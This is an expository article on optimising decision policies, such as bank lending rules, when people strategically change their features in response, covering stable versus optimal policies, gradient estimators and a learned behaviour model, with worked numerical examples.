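# Policy gradients when people respond to the policy: optimising a decision rule through a learned model of their behaviour

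## Decision rules that people respond to

A decision rule takes a person's recorded features, such as income, test scores or shopping history, and returns a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, offer a college place or give a discount. People who know roughly how the rule works and care about the result often change their features to get a better decision. For example, an applicant may pay down a credit card before asking for a mortgage, or a student may retake an English test. Once the rule is in use, people's features therefore differ from those in the data its designers used, and how they differ depends on the rule.

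Researchers call the rule a *policy* and the people it judges *agents*. The policy gives an agent who reports features x the favourable decision, called the *treatment*, with probability π_θ(x). The parameters θ are the numbers that the deployer (the bank, college or shop) can adjust, and a neural network may have millions of them.

### One round

Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, break the interaction into rounds. With a bank as the deployer, a round runs like this:

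1. The bank releases its current policy π_θ.
2. A batch of new applicants arrives. Each has fixed features v, which no effort will alter in the time available (age, past schooling), and a manipulable feature u, say the share of savings held in cash rather than stocks. The applicant starts at an original value u₀ and decides whether to change it.
3. Applicants report their features x = (u, v). The bank sees u after any change and usually never learns u₀.
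4. The bank approves each applicant with probability π_θ(x).
5. The bank sees how the approved loans turn out. It does not see how the refused ones would have gone.
6. The bank updates θ, and the next round starts with new applicants from the same population.

Step 1 is the most open to doubt, since few banks publish their scoring models. Chen and colleagues concede this, but answer that consultants and crowdsourced websites reverse-engineer such rules, which is feasible as long as the rules do not change drastically. That seems reasonable for college admissions, but less so for a lender that refits its model every month. Step 6 also implicitly assumes that each batch reacts to the current policy as if it were the first one ever released, so the model cannot represent an applicant who moved savings into cash because of last year's policy.

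Two quantities describe what the bank gains. The *treatment effect* τ(x) is the expected gain from treating rather than not treating someone who reports x. For a loan, refusing brings in nothing, so τ(x) is just the expected return on lending to that person. The *policy value* is the average gain over the features that people report in response to the policy:

V(θ) = E[π_θ(x) · τ(x)], with x distributed as agents report it under π_θ.

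The parameters θ enter this formula through both the decisions and the reports, so the gradient of V needs a term for each. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the reports' dependence on θ.

The usual assumption is that agents choose u as a *best response*, maximising the probability of treatment minus the cost of changing. In symbols, u maximises π_θ(u, v) − c·|u − u₀|, where c is the cost per unit of change. Suppose moving one step raises an applicant's approval probability from 0.4 to 0.8. An applicant whose cost is 0.3 moves, and one whose cost is 0.5 does not. Costs are in units of approval probability, so an applicant with a cost of 0.3 would give up thirty percentage points of approval chance to avoid the effort. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, points out that an agent may want the treatment even when treating them loses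 the deployer money. Bong also notes that agents' costs affect their behaviour but are not subtracted from the deployer's value.

### Where the subject comes from

Economists were writing about forecasts that alter what they forecast as early as Morgenstern in 1928, as *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) recounts. In computer science, the standard starting point is *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which builds on earlier work by Brückner and Scheffer. Its motivating example is a college that finds that the number of books in a household predicts success at school and uses it in admissions, so parents fill the attic with unread books. The paper models this as a game in which a player named Jury publishes a classifier and a player named Contestant can then alter the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant alters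 the input only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury wins by classifying the *original* input correctly.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) assume only that releasing a model with parameters θ produces some distribution of data D(θ), without modelling how individual players respond. Strategic classification is therefore a special case. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" such as "I apologize" performs an action rather than describing one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the borrowing.

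Both lines of work are about prediction, but a bank or a shop has to decide whom to treat, which is a different problem. Munro (2020), in *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, notes that the customers most likely to buy after receiving a coupon include many who would have bought anyway, so a good predictor of purchases makes a poor coupon policy. Munro also cites Alibaba, which offered a promotion to some customers who had left a product in their cart for 24 hours without checking out. Customers then began leaving things in their carts that they might otherwise have bought at once. When people's features don't depend on the policy, the best policy is to treat everyone with a positive treatment effect. Munro proved that this rule can stop being optimal when people respond, and that the best policy may treat some people with positive effects with a probability below one. Munro suggests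 that Alibaba might have earned more by giving the coupon with 80% probability.

### Stable and optimal policies

Perdomo and colleagues separated two senses in which a policy can be the best one. Write V(θ; θ′) for the value of policy θ on the reports that people make under policy θ′. A policy θ_S is *performatively stable* if no θ gives a higher V(θ; θ_S): on the reports it produces, nothing beats it. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it maximises V(θ; θ), where each candidate faces the reports that it would itself produce. (The original definitions minimise a loss, which comes to the same thing with the sign flipped.)

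Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is +1 or −1, the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and the forecaster announces ½ + θX and is scored by squared error. Take μ = ε = 0.2. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, and at X = +1 the forecaster announces 0.75, which is the true chance. The optimal choice is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3, and at X = +1 the forecaster announces 0.83 while the true chance is 0.77. Overstating the chance lowers the expected error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

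Checking whether a policy is stable takes only the data that policy induces. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable if the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. Checking whether a policy is optimal also requires the data that other policies would have produced, which nobody has until someone deploys those policies or models the response to them. Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise note that a deployer can certify that a policy is stable by refitting once, but certifying that it is optimal means comparing it with every alternative, each on its own induced data.

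### A bank with two kinds of applicant

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. The manipulable feature u is 0 or 1, half the applicants start at each value, and there are no fixed features. Lending is mildly profitable at u = 0, where τ(0) = 0.2, and very profitable at u = 1, where τ(1) = 1. The bank approves applicants with probability a at u = 0 and b at u = 1, where b ≥ a.

An applicant at 0 moves to 1 if the improvement in approval chances, b − a, exceeds a personal cost. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction b − a of the applicants at 0 will move. Munro (2022), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, an earlier version of the treatment-allocation paper, uses the same response rule for a feature with two values. Moving is a real improvement, because the applicant becomes a customer worth 1 to the bank. Tsirtsis, Tabibian and colleagues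 (2019), in *Optimal Decision Making Under Strategic Behavior*, give the similar example of a driver who collects fewer speeding tickets to get cheaper insurance and is probably a safer driver.

After the response, a share (1 − (b − a))/2 of applicants report 0 and a share (1 + (b − a))/2 report 1. The policy value is

V(a, b) = 0.2 · a · (1 − (b − a))/2 + b · (1 + (b − a))/2.

If the bank approves everyone (a = b = 1), nobody has a reason to move, and V = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. If it approves only those at 1 (a = 0, b = 1), everyone at 0 moves to 1, so all applicants are worth 1 and V = 1.0. No policy can do better, since no applicant is worth more than 1.

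Approving everyone is also stable. Under this policy, half the reports take each value and both groups are profitable, so any refusal loses money. The table compares three policies. The fourth column gives the value an analyst would forecast from data gathered while the bank approved everyone, and the last gives the value the bank would get.

| Approval at 0 (a) | Approval at 1 (b) | Share reporting 1 | Forecast from old data | Actual value |
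|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 0.55 | 0.775 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The forecast falls from row to row while the actual value rises. When b = 1, the value is 1 − 0.5a + 0.1a², which decreases as a goes from 0 to 1. The stable policy, a = 1, therefore has the lowest value of all policies that approve everybody at 1.

The better policy refuses some people even though the bank would gain 0.2 from approving each of them. This raises the bank's profit because the refusals are announced in advance, and people who expect to be refused move to where the bank gains 1. Refusing them only some of the time works less well, because those who find it harder to move stay where they are. A proof in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) uses the same fact, that people at a given feature value have the widest range of better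 values worth moving to when they have no chance of approval there.

V leaves out the burden that the bank's gain places on applicants. Every applicant gets a loan under either policy, but the half who started at 0 now have to make an effort for an approval they could have had without it. The burden of that effort averages 0.5 on their own scale.

### Why retraining does not find the better policy

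The usual remedy for data that have shifted is to collect new data and fit again. Here that means choosing each new policy as the best one for the reports that came in under the last. Suppose the bank starts with a sensible policy, a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. Seven in ten of the applicants at 0 move, so 15% of all applicants report 0 and 85% report 1, and the bank earns about 0.77. When the bank refits, both groups are profitable on the new data, so the new policy approves everyone, with a forecast value of 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 = 0.88. But nobody in the next batch has a reason to move, so the bank earns 0.6.

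Retraining has made things worse, and more of it will not help, because approving everyone again looks best on the new data. The bank would make the same choice even with a million applicants per round. Each refit treats the mix of reports as fixed, but refusing people at 0 helps only by changing that mix. Gradient steps that hold the reports fixed go wrong for the same reason.

Under the optimal policy, a = 0 and b = 1, nobody reports 0, so the data contain no information about a and every value of a ties for best. The optimal policy is therefore technically stable too, but only because Perdomo and colleagues allow ties to be broken either way. Raising the maximum cost from 1 to 1.1 removes the tie. One in eleven of the applicants at 0 then finds moving too costly and stays, and the policy earns about 0.95. Because these few rejected applicants are profitable, the refitted policy approves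 them for a forecast gain of 0.009, and the value drops to 0.6 in the next round.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss curves strongly enough in θ and the data respond smoothly. The bank's problem doesn't meet the curvature condition, because its value on fixed reports is a linear function of a and b. But a strongly curved loss can also have a bad stable point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with the loss −βθz + (γ/2)θ², where the outcome z always equals εθ. If β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0. The deployer's actual loss, once z responds to θ, is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. The paper compares a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas hold up outside.

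The best policy can also refuse profitable people when a feature has more than two values. Tsirtsis and colleagues give an example with three. Lending to a person at the best, middle and worst value earns the bank 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively, and 10%, 40% and 50% of people start at those values. If people did not respond to the policy, the bank should approve everyone, earning an average of 0.48 per person. When they do respond, the best policy approves people with probability 1 at the best value, 0.7 at the middle and 0 at the worst, and earns 0.66 per person under the paper's assumed costs of changing value. The 0.7 is high enough to draw people up from the worst value, for whom the cost of reaching the best value is too high, and just low enough that people who started in the middle still find it worth moving up.

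All of this depends on applicants actually improving. If applicants at 0 only pretended to be at 1, each would still be worth 0.2, and approving only those who report 1 would earn the bank 0.6, the same as approving everyone.

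## The gradient of a policy's value when people respond

Retraining doesn't find the better policy because each refit treats the reports as fixed. The bank can instead change its policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises V fastest, taking applicants' reactions into account. That direction is the gradient ∇V, which consists of the rate at which V changes with each parameter in θ.

### Deriving the two terms

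Let p(x; π_θ) be the probability that a person reports x while policy π_θ is in force. The policy value is then a sum over all possible reports (an integral if the features are continuous):

V(θ) = Σ_x π_θ(x) · τ(x) · p(x; π_θ).

The gradient follows in four lines:

1. ∇V = Σ_x ∇[π_θ(x) · τ(x) · p(x; π_θ)], since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.
2. ∇V = Σ_x ∇π_θ(x) · τ(x) · p(x; π_θ) + Σ_x π_θ(x) · τ(x) · ∇p(x; π_θ), by the product rule.
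3. ∇p = p · ∇log p, since the derivative of log p is ∇p/p.
4. ∇V = E[∇π_θ(x) · τ(x) + π_θ(x) · τ(x) · ∇log p(x; π_θ)], with x distributed as people report it under π_θ.

Line 2 has no derivative of τ because Chen and colleagues assume that the gain from treating someone who reports x is the same whichever policy led them to report it. Without that assumption there is a third term. Line 1 requires p to change smoothly with θ, which it does in the bank example because applicants' costs differ. If they all had the same cost, they would all move at once when b − a passed that cost, and V would have no gradient at that point.

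The first part of line 4, the *direct term*, measures what the bank gains by changing its decisions while everyone's report stays fixed. The second part, the *response term*, measures what the bank gains when people move between feature values while the decision at each value stays fixed. A person who reports x brings in π_θ(x) · τ(x) on average, so the response term adds up these amounts, weighted by how fast people arrive at or leave each x.

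V(θ; θ′) is the value of policy θ on the reports people make under policy θ′. The direct term is its derivative with respect to the first argument, and the response term is its derivative with respect to the second. At a stable policy that is not at a limit, such as a probability of 1, the direct term is zero, so ascent on the direct term alone (the *plain policy gradient*) stops there, however large the response term is. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same point about the gradient of a prediction loss.

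A deployer can also put a different model in each slot. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) studies institutions that disclose one model and decide with another. People respond to the disclosed model, so the response term becomes the gradient for that model and the direct term becomes the gradient for the model that makes the decisions. A bank could announce that it refuses everyone at u = 0 and then quietly approve those who report 0 anyway. The paper proves that such an institution can do better than an honest one, and argues for regulation on that ground.

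### The bank's gradient

When the bank approves everyone, a = b = 1 and half the applicants report each value. Here we take the derivative with respect to a, the approval probability at u = 0.

The direct term is the gain from lending to an applicant who reports 0, times the share of applicants who report 0, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For the response term, the share reporting 0 is (1 − (b − a))/2, which rises by 0.5 per unit of a, while the share reporting 1 falls by the same amount. Each applicant who reports 0 brings in 0.2 and each who reports 1 brings in 1, so the response term is 0.2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.4. The two terms sum to −0.3.

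The plain policy gradient keeps only the +0.1 term, so it has the wrong sign, and the bank goes on approving everyone. To see the two terms as money, suppose the bank lowers a from 1 to 0.99. It gives up 1% of the loans to the half of applicants at 0, losing 0.001. But 0.5% of all applicants move from 0 to 1, where each is worth 0.8 more, a gain of 0.004. V rises from 0.600 to 0.603.

The bank doesn't know that the slope of the response is 0.5 and has to estimate it. If its estimate is s, the response term is 0.2s − s = −0.8s and the total is 0.1 − 0.8s. This is negative whenever s exceeds 0.125, so the bank can underestimate the response by a factor of almost four and still move a in the right direction. At the policy a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, where only 15% of applicants report 0, the direct term is 0.03 and the estimate only has to exceed about 0.035.

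Overestimating the slope does harm when the true slope is small. If it were 0.1, the total would be +0.02 and the bank should leave a at 1, but an estimate of 0.5 would lead it to refuse profitable applicants for too little in return. A rough estimate also helps less when the policy is a neural network, because each parameter affects the approval probabilities of thousands of people. The gradient adds up their contributions, so the sizes of the terms matter as well as their signs.

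### Three ways to compute the response term

The direct term is easy to estimate from the observed reports and an estimate of τ. The response term is harder to estimate, and there are three standard ways to write it. In the table, φ maps a person's original feature u₀ to the reported one. The *evaluation vector* ζ(v, π) lists the probability that policy π treats someone with fixed features v at each possible value of u.

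| Form | Response term | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | E[π · τ · ∇log p] | The derivative of log p, and τ at the values people report |
| Pathwise | E[∂φ/∂θ · ∂(π · τ)/∂u] | The map φ, and the slope of τ in u |
| Exact sum | E over v of Σ_u π · τ · ∇p(u given ζ) | The derivative of p, and τ at every value of u |

The vector ζ comes from Chen and colleagues, who assume that u takes finitely many values and that the policy and v influence a person's report only through ζ. The probability of a report is then p(u given ζ) times p(v). Nobody can change v, so p(v) does not depend on θ, and the bank never has to model the fixed features, of which there may be dozens. By the chain rule, ∇log p is the derivative of log p(u given ζ) with respect to ζ, times the derivative of ζ with respect to θ. The bank can compute the second factor exactly from its own policy, but it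 must estimate the first, which Chen and colleagues do with a classifier.

### The score-function form

Line 4 of the derivation already has this form. For each applicant, the bank multiplies π · τ by ∇log p, which statisticians call the *score*, and averages over the batch. In reinforcement learning, the method is called REINFORCE. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) reports that several groups derived it independently in the 1960s, one of them for the design of nuclear reactors.

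The quantity inside the average may be discontinuous, because the estimator uses only its value and never its slope. Ignoring the slope makes the estimate noisy (*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, 2026).

The bank example shows how noisy the estimate is. At a = b = 1 the score is +1 for a report of 0 and −1 for a report of 1, so an applicant at 0 contributes 0.2 to the response term and an applicant at 1 contributes −1. The average is −0.4, which is far from either contribution. Adding the direct term changes the contributions to 0.4 and −1, and the estimated total from a batch of ten applicants then has the wrong sign about 5% of the time.

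Subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from every π · τ can reduce the noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the score averages to zero. If the bank subtracts 0.6, its average gain, the contributions become (0.2 − 0.6) × 1 and (1 − 0.6) × (−1). Both equal −0.4, so the response term has no noise. This happens because the example has two equally common values. In general, a baseline reduces the noise without removing it.

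Rarely reported values are a worse problem, because the score divides by p. Suppose 1% of applicants report some value, each of these applicants is worth 1 to the bank, and their share rises by 0.5 per unit of θ. The true contribution of this value to the gradient is 0.5. The estimator averages a contribution of 50 from one applicant in a hundred and 0 from the others, so the standard deviation is about 5 per applicant.

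If nobody reports a particular value now but some people would after a small change in θ, the score-function estimate of the gradient can be biased, however large the batch. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. Its mean is θ/2, so the true gradient is ½, but the score-function estimate averages −½ because it uses only draws from the current range and misses the values that become possible as θ grows.

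Earlier work on performative prediction used this form with an assumed family of distributions. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Izzo and colleagues in which the reports follow, for example, a mixture of Gaussians whose centres move with θ. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also assumes a family. It uses the score to estimate the effect of the distribution's parameters, and finite differences to estimate how those parameters change with θ. All such methods are weak because they rely on the assumed family, and few banks could write down a formula for the distribution of their applicants.

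### The pathwise form

In the second form, each person's reported feature u is a function of their original feature u₀ and of θ, written u = φ(u₀; θ). For each person, the distance moved per unit of θ is multiplied by the change in the bank's gain per unit of movement, and the response term is the average of these products.

Both factors must exist, and in the two-value example the first, the derivative of φ, is no help. Each applicant either stays at 0 or moves to 1, so a tiny change in a leaves almost everyone where they were, and the derivative is zero except for an applicant whose cost exactly equals b − a. A pathwise estimate built from individual applicants would therefore give a response term of zero, leaving the bank with the plain gradient.

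A deployer can avoid this problem by differentiating the movement of a whole group, which is smooth. In a simulation of long-term fairness, *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compares an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which takes the population's behaviour as given, with one that uses a differentiable model of how group averages respond and differentiates through it.

Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, worked out the pathwise form for prediction problems, where the aim is to minimise a loss. They assume a *push-forward* model: the data that people produce under θ are φ(U; θ), where U has a fixed distribution and φ is a differentiable, invertible function. Their gradient has the familiar two terms, and the estimator for the second is

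(1/n) Σ_i [∂φ/∂θ at the original value of person i]ᵀ · [slope of the loss at that person's data].

The deployer needs to know φ but not the distribution of U. They must still recover each person's original value by inverting φ, unless φ is a shift, φ(U; θ) = U + Π(θ). In a shift everyone moves by the same amount, so the derivative doesn't depend on the starting point and the original values aren't needed. Best responses can also produce a shift. In one case that Kehrenberg and colleagues list, people with a quadratic cost of changing who face a linear score all move by a fixed multiple of θ.

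Cyffers and colleagues compare the variance of the two forms for predicting a Gaussian vector under squared error, where the vector's mean moves linearly with the prediction. They can solve this case completely. The table gives the variance per sample as a multiple of the pathwise variance. It uses their formulas at the point where the expected response term is zero, the most favourable point for the score function.

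| Dimension of the data | Pathwise | Score function | Score function with the best constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 42 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 2,652 | 51 |

The gap is modest in one dimension and hardly matters with a baseline, but it becomes decisive when people can change many features at once. For the bank, only the features people can change count towards the dimension, because the fixed ones have dropped out of the score. The last row therefore overstates the difficulty of the bank's problem.

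The score-function estimator can also have lower variance than the pathwise one. Mohamed and colleagues computed both variances for a family of cost functions with an adjustable peak, and found that as the peak sharpened, the pathwise variance rose while the score-function variance could fall. A policy π close to a hard cutoff has a similar shape. It is flat almost everywhere and very steep for the few applicants near the cutoff, so a pathwise estimate would depend on those few.

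### When the pathwise objective is convex

When minimising a loss, convexity guarantees that following the gradient leads to the best policy. Earlier results obtained convexity by requiring the response to be weak compared with the curvature of the loss. Cyffers and colleagues noticed that the direction of the response can matter more than its strength. Their first example is a seller who sets a price θ and faces demand μ − Πθ. Revenue is (μ − Πθ)θ, which has a single peak at μ/(2Π) for any positive Π. With μ = 10 and Π = 2, the best price is 2.5. Retraining fails here because it treats demand as fixed, so a higher price always looks better and the price grows without limit.

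Their theorem covers classifiers that score a person by a weighted sum of features, xᵀθ. People in the favoured class stay put, those in the other class shift by Πθ, and the true classes don't change. The loss after people respond is convex in θ if the loss function is squared error or a standard one such as the logistic or hinge loss, and Π is positive semidefinite. This condition on Π means that θᵀΠθ is never negative, so people's responses make the problem harder or leave it unchanged. For the logistic and hinge losses, the proof is short. A person in the unfavoured class who started at U₀ now scores U₀ᵀθ + θᵀΠθ, which is convex in θ however large Π is. The loss for that person is a convex function that rises with the score, so it is convex in θ too.

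The extra term θᵀΠθ also penalises large weights, so the best classifier has smaller weights when people respond more. This may be why retraining with an ordinary penalty on large weights did fairly well in earlier experiments.

The theorem doesn't apply to the bank, because the theorem assumes that people game the classifier without changing their true class, and the bank's applicants improve when they move. The bank is maximising V, so it would want V to curve downwards, but at b = 1, V = 1 − 0.5a + 0.1a², which curves upwards.

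The experiments in the same paper are small and use simulated responses. In a two-dimensional problem with one class that moves, all the methods did equally well when there was no response. As the response grew, the full gradient increasingly outperformed the plain one, and the plain gradient with a weight penalty fell between them. In a seven-dimensional problem where two dimensions could be manipulated, training with the score-function estimate became unstable when the data were tightly clustered, and even where it converged, the pathwise version converged faster. On a housing dataset where sellers could adjust three features, such as the number of bedrooms, the pathwise method's advantage over the plain gradient again increased as the shifts grew.

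Cyffers and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the deployer knows Π. They started from Π = 0, which gives the plain gradient, and re-estimated Π by regression after every deployment. The results were close to those with the true Π, but they have no proof that this procedure converges, and learning much about Π takes about as many deployments as there are dimensions. The simulated people always moved by a linear shift, as the method assumes, so none of these experiments tests what happens when φ is wrong.

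### The exact sum

When u has a handful of values, the bank can skip sampling. Line 2 of the derivation contains ∇p itself, and the logarithm enters only in line 3, where it turns the sum into an average over reports. Stopping at line 2 gives, for each applicant with fixed features v,

Σ_u π_θ(u, v) · τ(u, v) · ∇p(u given ζ(v, π_θ)),

which the bank then averages over the applicants in the batch. Nothing here divides by p. In the example of the rare value that 1% of applicants report, the sum contains the 0.5 directly, with no contribution of 50 from one person in a hundred.

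Reinforcement learning uses the same technique in *all-action* methods, where the "action" corresponds to the report and the "state" to the fixed features. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (Petit et al., 2019) explains why this reduces the variance by splitting it into a part due to which states came up and a part due to which action was sampled in each. Summing over actions removes the second part. The bank example has no fixed features, so no variance remains and every applicant contributes exactly −0.4. *Expected Policy Gradients* (2017) also concludes that the estimate need not use the action actually taken.

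Chen and colleagues' algorithm uses the score-function form, and their convergence proof assumes that every value of u has at least some minimum probability ι under both the true distribution p and the fitted model q. They write that this lower bound "cannot be bypassed" because the gradient contains a logarithm. That is right for their estimator, and their bound on the error in ∇log p includes a factor of 1/ι², which is 10,000 if ι is 1%. But they also assume that u takes finitely many values, so the exact sum is available. The corresponding error is the gap between ∇p and ∇q, which one of their lemmas bounds without dividing by ι.

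The exact sum is also less sensitive to a bad fit at rare values. In the score-function form, the applicants come from the true distribution p while the score comes from the model q, so each value of u gets an extra weight of p/q. If 5% of people report a value and the model predicts 0.5%, its contribution is ten times too large. The exact sum has no such weight, although an error in the slope of q affects both forms.

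The sum takes little computation. Chen and colleagues recommend between 5 and 20 values of u, and the bank already has to evaluate its policy at each of them to obtain ζ.

The main drawback is the extra information needed. *On Many-Actions Policy Gradient* (2022) notes that using many actions requires value estimates for actions that nobody took. Here the bank needs τ(u, v) at values that an applicant with those fixed features did not report. A robot in a simulator can go back and try the other actions, but a bank can't rerun an applicant, so it must estimate τ by extrapolating from other people. Some minimum of reports at each value therefore still matters, as Chen and colleagues say in a second argument for their lower bound. The sum weights each τ by π, so errors at values where the bank approves almost nobody have little effect on the response term. The risk is greatest at values with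 high approval and few reports, such as a top credit band that hardly anyone has reached yet, and the bank is often trying to draw people to these values.

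## Training a classifier to predict the response

To compute the response term, the bank needs to know how the share of applicants reporting each value of u changes when their approval chances change. The bank can't learn this from a single record, because each applicant faces one set of approval chances and reports one value. Chen and colleagues use a classifier as their response model and call it a "behavior model". They fit it to many such records and then differentiate it.

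### What goes in and what comes out

Every applicant in every round supplies one training example. Suppose u takes the values 0 and 1, as before, and the policy also uses age and credit history. Four records might look like this:

| Round | Fixed features v | Approval chance at u = 0 | Approval chance at u = 1 | Reported u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age 22, short credit history | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 |
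| 1 | Age 45, long credit history | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | Age 23, short credit history | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | Age 51, long credit history | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |

The classifier takes the evaluation vector ζ, here the two approval chances, and outputs a probability for each value of u. The training label is the value the applicant reported. With ten values of u, the classifier has ten inputs and ten outputs. We write q(u given ζ) for its estimate of the true probability p(u given ζ).

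Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log q(u given ζ) over the values that applicants reported. This loss is lowest when q matches the true shares. If 65% of the applicants who face approval chances of 0.5 and 0.8 report 1, their average loss is −0.65 · log q − 0.35 · log(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability that they report 1. This is smallest at q = 0.65. So the classifier estimates the probability of each report rather than guessing the most likely one.

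The original value u₀ appears nowhere in these records. In the bank example, the share reporting 1 is ½ + ½(b − a), where the first half started there and the rest moved. The classifier fits the total, and the gradient only needs the change in the total, so the bank never has to separate the two groups. (A hidden u₀ can still distort the fit if it is related to the approval chances.)

Any classifier works if its output varies smoothly with its input. Chen and colleagues mostly use a small neural network. They also try a Gaussian process classifier, which is smoother but works poorly with many inputs. Decision trees are unsuitable because their predictions are constant between jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

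### Why the input is not θ

Earlier methods that model the response usually treat the reports as a function of the parameters θ. But applicants deciding whether to sell their stocks care about their chances of approval, not about θ. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite a remark by Izzo and colleagues that people would react to a model's particular parameters only if most of them were data scientists. Many values of θ can also give the same policy. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network along with their weights changes θ but leaves every approval probability the same, so it can't change anyone's behaviour.

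Using ζ instead of θ as the input also gives the bank far more data. In Chen and colleagues' simulated test, the policy has 1,351 parameters and the response model trains on 30 rounds of 3,000 applicants. With θ as input, the model would have 30 distinct values to learn from, in a space of 1,351 dimensions. The evaluation vector ζ has only five entries, one for each level of u, and it varies between applicants because their fixed features differ, so the same 30 rounds supply up to 90,000 values of ζ. When Chen and colleagues used θ as the input, the model failed to learn the response.

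In round 1 of the table above, the bank deployed a single policy, but moving from 0 to 1 was worth 0.5 to the younger applicant and 0.2 to the older one. Their reports therefore provide extra information, because they show how people react to two different rewards. Chen and Li's slides on the method, *Practical Performative Policy Learning*, contrast this "batch feedback" with methods that compress each round into one number or one estimate. One such method is the finite-difference method in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*. Its main version deploys two altered policies per parameter at every step, which would mean 2,702 extra deployments per step for a policy of this size.

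The saving depends on an assumption about what people consider when they respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two alternatives. In work by Mofakhami and colleagues, people's reports can depend on any of the model's outputs, for anyone. In *outcome performativity*, a person's features don't change, and their outcome depends only on the prediction made about them. The evaluation vector falls between these two. It assumes that applicants consider what the policy would do to them at each value of u and ignore how it treats people with other fixed features. This is plausible for a loan, but less so for a college with a fixed number of places, where one applicant's chances depend on how many others retake the test.

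ζ may also not be enough to predict the response. If older applicants tend to start with more cash, a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same approval chances will report 1 with different probabilities. Chen and colleagues' formula leaves this out, but their simulations make u₀ depend on v, and an appendix on those experiments lists both ζ and v as inputs to the response model. Adding v does not change the gradient formula, but it makes the classifier's task harder because it must separate v's direct effect from its effect through ζ.

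### From the classifier to the gradient

In symbols, the chain rule that links reports to the policy's parameters is

∇_θ log p(u given ζ) = ∇_ζ log p(u given ζ) · ∇_θ ζ(v, π_θ).

The bank puts q in place of p in the first factor, which has five entries for each applicant in the simulated test. The second factor is a table of 5 × 1,351 derivatives. In practice, software handles both factors in one pass. It feeds ζ to the classifier, takes the log-probability of the value that the applicant reported, and backpropagates through the classifier and then the policy to θ. The classifier's weights stay fixed during this step.

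The gradient depends on the slope of q, but training only rewards accurate values of q. Suppose the true share reporting 1 rises with the gap b − a at a slope of 0.5, and q follows the same line with a small zigzag that repeats every 0.04 of the gap. Even if q is never wrong by more than 0.01, its slope can alternate between −0.5 and 1.5. An accurate response model can therefore give a useless gradient. The convergence theorem excludes such cases by assuming that p and q both belong to a family of smooth functions.

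A smooth classifier can help even when the true response isn't smooth. If every applicant had the same cost of 0.3, the share reporting 1 would jump when the gap reached 0.3. The true slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the bank has no gradient to follow towards a wider gap. A classifier fitted to records from both sides replaces the jump with a rising curve, whose slope has the right sign at a gap of, say, 0.25. Chen and colleagues' main tests give all agents the same cost, so the method probably benefits from this smoothing. With more data and a more flexible classifier, the curve would become steeper and the useful slope would shrink to a narrow band around 0.3.

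The bank also knows that raising the approval chance at u = 1 should not make fewer people report 1, and that raising all the chances by the same amount should not make anyone move, but the classifier's training enforces neither rule. Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2024) build both into their model in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*. Their agents choose from a finite set of actions, weighing the benefit of each against a random personal cost. The share choosing an action then depends only on differences in benefit and never falls as that action's advantage grows. They deploy several models, record the shares after each, and fit the closest set of shares that satisfies both conditions.

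With two actions, this amounts to estimating the distribution of costs. Suppose 58%, 67% and 65% of applicants report 1 when the gap is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with equal numbers in each round. The last two shares are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with 66%. This removes some noise but leaves a flat stretch where the estimated slope is zero, so the fit is poorly suited to a gradient method. Each deployment also gives only one set of shares, because all agents face the same benefits.

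### The algorithm

Chen and colleagues call their method *Strategic Policy Gradient*. It has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** For T₀ rounds, the bank deploys its policy, records each applicant's features, decision, outcome and evaluation vector, and updates its estimate τ̂ of the treatment effect. It then takes one step with the plain policy gradient.
2. **Fitting.** The bank pools the warm-up records and trains the response model on them once.
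3. **Full gradient.** In each later round, the bank deploys its policy, collects a batch of reports and takes one step along the average of ∇π_θ(x) · τ̂(x) + π_θ(x) · τ̂(x) · ∇log q(u given ζ).

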